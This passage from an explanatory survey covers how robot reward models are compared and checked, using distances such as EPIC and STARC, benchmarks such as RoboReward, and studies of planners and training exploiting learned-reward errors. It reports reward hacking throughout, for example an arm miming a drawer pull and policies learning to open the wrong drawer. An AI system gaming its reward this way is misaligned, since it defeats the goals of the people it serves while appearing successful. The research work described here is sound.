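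EPIC draws states independently, so it can include impossible moves, such as the cup being on the table at one moment and in the owner's hand at the next. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), a neural network gives inaccurate rewards for moves so unlike its training data. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses the environment's transition probabilities when it removes shaping. Computing EPIC exactly also requires every transition, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as feasible only in small environments. An environment with 10,000 states and four actions has 400 million transitions.

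### A distance for one known environment

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) objects that EPIC's regret bound covers only optimal policies, which trained robots may never reach. The paper defines regret for any pair of policies and shows that, under this definition, EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret. DARD has no proven regret bound.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions. If the distance between the learned and true rewards is small, switching to a policy that scores higher on the learned reward cannot lower the true reward by much, but if it is large, some such switch lowers the true reward a lot. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions.

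To compute a STARC distance, one standardises each reward, divides it by its overall size and measures the difference. One way to standardise a reward is to pick any policy $\pi$ and compute

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right] - V^{\pi}(s).$$

This is the gain from taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, instead of following $\pi$ from the start. The aligned reward polytope uses the same kind of one-step comparison, but only to check whether right actions score higher than wrong ones. STARC distance also depends on the sizes of the gains and the order of bad policies, so the cautious coffee robot has a distance above zero even on the table where it is exactly aligned.

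STARC's standardised reward depends on the environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. A reward of 10 for $x$ and 0 for $y$ is worth 5 on average, the same as a reward of 5 for either outcome, so every policy does equally well under both and STARC treats them as equal. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to $y$, the first reward gives 0 and the second gives 5. EPIC treats the two as different because it ignores the transition probabilities. As a result, it can't bound regret from below, and Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can do so for arbitrary environments. For example, if the next state were random whatever the robot did, even the worst reward would cause no regret.

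All these distances compare a learned reward with a reference reward. Researchers have a reference in a benchmark, but the coffee's owner doesn't. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute on a large set of human data. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward at a distance of 0.1 from the substitute is at most 0.15 from the true one. But confirming the 0.05 requires access to the true reward. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping rewards learned in different ways, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right. This works only if the rewards in the group don't all have the same errors.

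### Accurate on test data, wrong under search

When researchers have no reference reward, they usually hold back some human judgements from training and measure how often the network agrees with them. The problem with this check is that low training error does not guarantee low regret, as Fluri and colleagues (2025) state in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

A learned reward function can have a tiny average error and still mislead a planner, because optimisation selects high scores, including mistaken ones. Suppose a network scores one trajectory in a thousand far too high and all others correctly. A planner that samples 1,000 trajectories and picks the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of sampling at least one overrated trajectory. With 5,000 samples, the chance is 99%.

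A low average error would be enough if the test data covered every state well. If each state makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, an average error of $e$ limits the error in any one state to $e/p$, and the regret to

$$\frac{2e}{p(1-\gamma)}.$$

With 1,000 equally common states, an average error of 0.001 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives a limit of 20. For camera images, $p$ is practically zero, so the limit is useless.

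A network can also learn the wrong reason for people's preferences. If every clip the owner preferred happened to show a blue mug, the network could learn to reward blue mugs. It would still score well on held-out clips from the same recordings, because they would contain the same coincidence. Tien, He and colleagues (2023) studied such errors in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

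In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured what happens when a robot searches for actions that such a network scores highly. At each step, their planner creates 256 variations on the actions of a policy that copies demonstrations. It scores the variations with a small network trained on preferences and carries out the first action of their weighted average. Gentle search weights the variations almost equally, while hard search strongly favours those with the highest scores. The table shows the average true return in five of their simulated settings.

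| Task and labels | Copied policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah), 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

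The network trained on human labels had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but the worst result. Under hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, and in one recorded run the arm made a pulling motion in front of the handle without touching it. However, hard search raised the return for opening a window from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. With 2,000 synthetic labels, it also improved results for the drawer but still worsened them for sliding the plate.

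The human labels seem to have failed because the person could not tell the two options apart in 55 of the 300 pairs. Hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs when Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, but in none when they left out those 55 and put the rest in their true order. A verification test can leave out close pairs because a small error on them does the human little harm, but a planner that compares many similar actions needs them.

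Accuracy on the planner's own candidates was therefore the most useful measure. The drawer network trained on 500 labels agreed with 88% of held-out labels, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. Bakshi and Bose prove that a tester who knows only how widely the network's errors vary across the candidates can guarantee a gain from search if and only if this correlation is positive.

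One check uses 100 ranked pairs of the planner's candidates to decide how hard to search. With pairs ranked by true return, the planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate and kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return. The results depended on who ranked the pairs. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the pairs, the drawer opened in five of ten runs. With the other person's rankings, the planner barely searched and the drawer opened every time. Comparing several networks trained on the same labels was less reliable, because the networks shared mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

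### A benchmark for robot reward models

Many newer reward models are vision-language models, large networks that take in both images and text. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model received a video and an instruction and gave a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (the final state meets every requirement of the instruction).

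Most recordings of robots show successes, so the researchers had to create failures. They kept a video and changed the instruction, for example by pairing a video of a pepper going into a pot with an instruction to put it on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. A person then checked every test example and discarded those whose label the video didn't support. This check makes the labels more trustworthy, but it may remove ambiguous cases that a robot would meet in use.

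| Model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Weakest of the 22 | 1.61 |

Lee and colleagues trained the two RoboReward models on 45,072 similar examples with different tasks. The larger model came first overall, but its error was 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot.

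The benchmark partly predicted training results. In three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the success of the robot trained on it. The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and ran 20 trials of each.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
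| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

These results show that a much more accurate model usually trains robots better, but not that a given error is small enough to be safe. Suppose a model gave 5 points to a tenth of all episodes when they deserved 1, and scored the rest correctly. Its average error would be 0.4, lower than that of any model in the benchmark, but a robot trained with it could still learn to produce the failures that the model overrated.

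In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, from human ratings to a model's own confidence. They found that the judgements that take the least time and resources to get generally give the least information about whether the robot did the task. They also argue that the accuracy a method needs depends on its use. Occasional errors average out when the method only sorts existing recordings, but when a robot trains on the method's scores, overrating one kind of failure can ruin the result.

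According to the survey, agreement rates often lack a margin of error and apply only to the kind of video tested. A 90% agreement rate on 100 clips has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. One method was eight percentage points less accurate on videos from a neural-network simulator than on real recordings of the same tasks. Wan and colleagues propose scoring a trained robot with several methods not used in its training. In September 2026, they wrote that there was little research on how far a robot can optimise a learned score before the score stops tracking the task. Bakshi and Bose's experiments appeared two months later, and another study came out in between.

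### When success and failure rise together

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a vision-language model that scores robot videos. The study compared Robometer with RoboReward 8B and with a simulator signal that showed whether the robot had completed the task. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of trials and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

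| Reward used in training | Change in success, in points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

RoboReward 8B ranked first on its own benchmark, but training on it increased wrong-drawer failures more than it increased successes. A tester who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement with either model.

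The problem did not show up in the usual accuracy figure either. Robometer scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures are easy to recognise because the robot barely moves anything. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, the figure is 54%, little better than guessing.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for training that keeps a robot close to its original behaviour. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each trajectory by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for the rest. If every trajectory had the average score of its group, $\beta = 0.5$ would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Wrong-drawer failures can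 become more common without scoring higher than successes, because both replace attempts that achieve nothing.

This suggests a check before training. The tester runs the untrained robot, labels the outcomes and sees whether a harmful one scores above the average of the outcomes it could replace. Luo and colleagues tried this check in nine studies, and its prediction was right in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. For example, they predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube in one arrangement of a block-stacking task, and it did so in 69% of trials after training, up from 20%. They predicted that this would not happen in two other arrangements, and there the error disappeared.

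The drawer problem also appeared on a real robot arm, where policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 10% for policies trained on true completion. The researchers corrected it by changing how the reward was calculated. After each simulated attempt, they returned the objects that the instruction had not mentioned to their starting positions, rendered the video again and scored that. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points in simulation. This correction requires a simulator during training. The check won't find a kind of failure that nobody has thought to label, because it relies on a person or program that can recognise the harmful outcome.

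### Choosing the best of many candidates

A robot can also use a score without further training. In best-of-N selection, it samples $N$ short sequences of movements, scores each one and carries out the one with the highest score. More candidates make it more likely that a good one is available, but also that a bad one has a mistakenly high score. Bakshi and Bose prove that if the network's errors have a spread of $\sigma$ across the candidates, the top one can be overrated, relative to the average, by as much as $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$. With 256 candidates, that is about 16 times the spread. In their experiments with a network trained on 500 comparisons, picking the highest-scoring of 16 candidates gave a lower return than picking one at random, for both the drawer and the plate. With 2,000 comparisons, selection helped for every $N$ they tried.

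Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-N selection on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. They ran 60 simulated cases ten times each, with up to 75 candidates. A second simulation predicted the next five steps, and a fixed formula, rather than a neural network, scored them with equal weight on safety and progress. The researchers then added errors to this second simulation, so they knew exactly what was wrong with the scores. One kind of error shifted the predicted positions of objects by around 10 cm, and two others made the predicted arm too responsive or too sluggish.

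| Setting | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, accurate scores | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All cases, inaccurate scores | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Human-safety tasks at the top difficulty level, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda can, shifted positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
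| Placing a banana, arm too sluggish | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

On average, selection with inaccurate scores did not make the robot worse, but it lost part of the gain in safe completion and most of the gain in safety that accurate scores would have given. The researchers picked the examples in the last three rows after seeing the results, and the soda and banana figures come from only ten episodes per setting. The drop in the human-safety tasks persisted with 18 repetitions, from 77% to 64%. Other groups showed no steady decline. For example, in the same human-safety tasks with shifted positions, safe completion was 56% with 5 candidates, 48% with 30 and 56% with 75.

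Individual decisions give the clearest evidence of a problem. The researchers took saved decisions from runs with shifted positions and considered only candidate actions that the verifier's simulation predicted to be safe. The best of the first 5 candidates was unsafe at 95 decisions, and the best of all 75 was unsafe at 161. Rejecting actions with a predicted violation can't prevent these cases, because the simulation predicted none.

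Choosing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped somewhat. With 75 candidates and an overly responsive arm, the best setting for this method raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and lowered violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. With shifted positions, the improvement was about one point. Adjusting the weights for safety and progress reduced violations in some tasks but increased them in others.

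### Completing the task the way a person wants

Most of these checks test whether the robot completed its task. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a robot can behave a certain way from alignment, which is whether the people affected think it should. A robot that picks up a bag of chips and crushes them has followed the instruction but hasn't done what the person wanted. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it not to mix bleach and ammonia, though the instruction mentions neither.

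In RoboReward, an episode earns a perfect score of 5 if its final state meets all the requirements of the instruction. If the instruction is to bring the coffee, a robot that carries the cup over a laptop without spilling scores the same as one that goes around it. Safety constraints like those in Khattar and colleagues' tasks can catch some of this behavior, but someone has to write them in advance, and they are the same for every user. Wan and colleagues note that, across benchmarks that measure safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

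A tester could check whether the model agrees with the owner's values by showing the owner pairs of successful deliveries that take different routes, asking which she prefers, and comparing her answers with the model's scores. Even a very accurate model might fail this test because it takes in only a video and an instruction. It gives the same delivery the same score for an owner who cares about the laptop and one who doesn't, unless the first owner mentions the laptop in her instruction or the model has some other information about who is asking.
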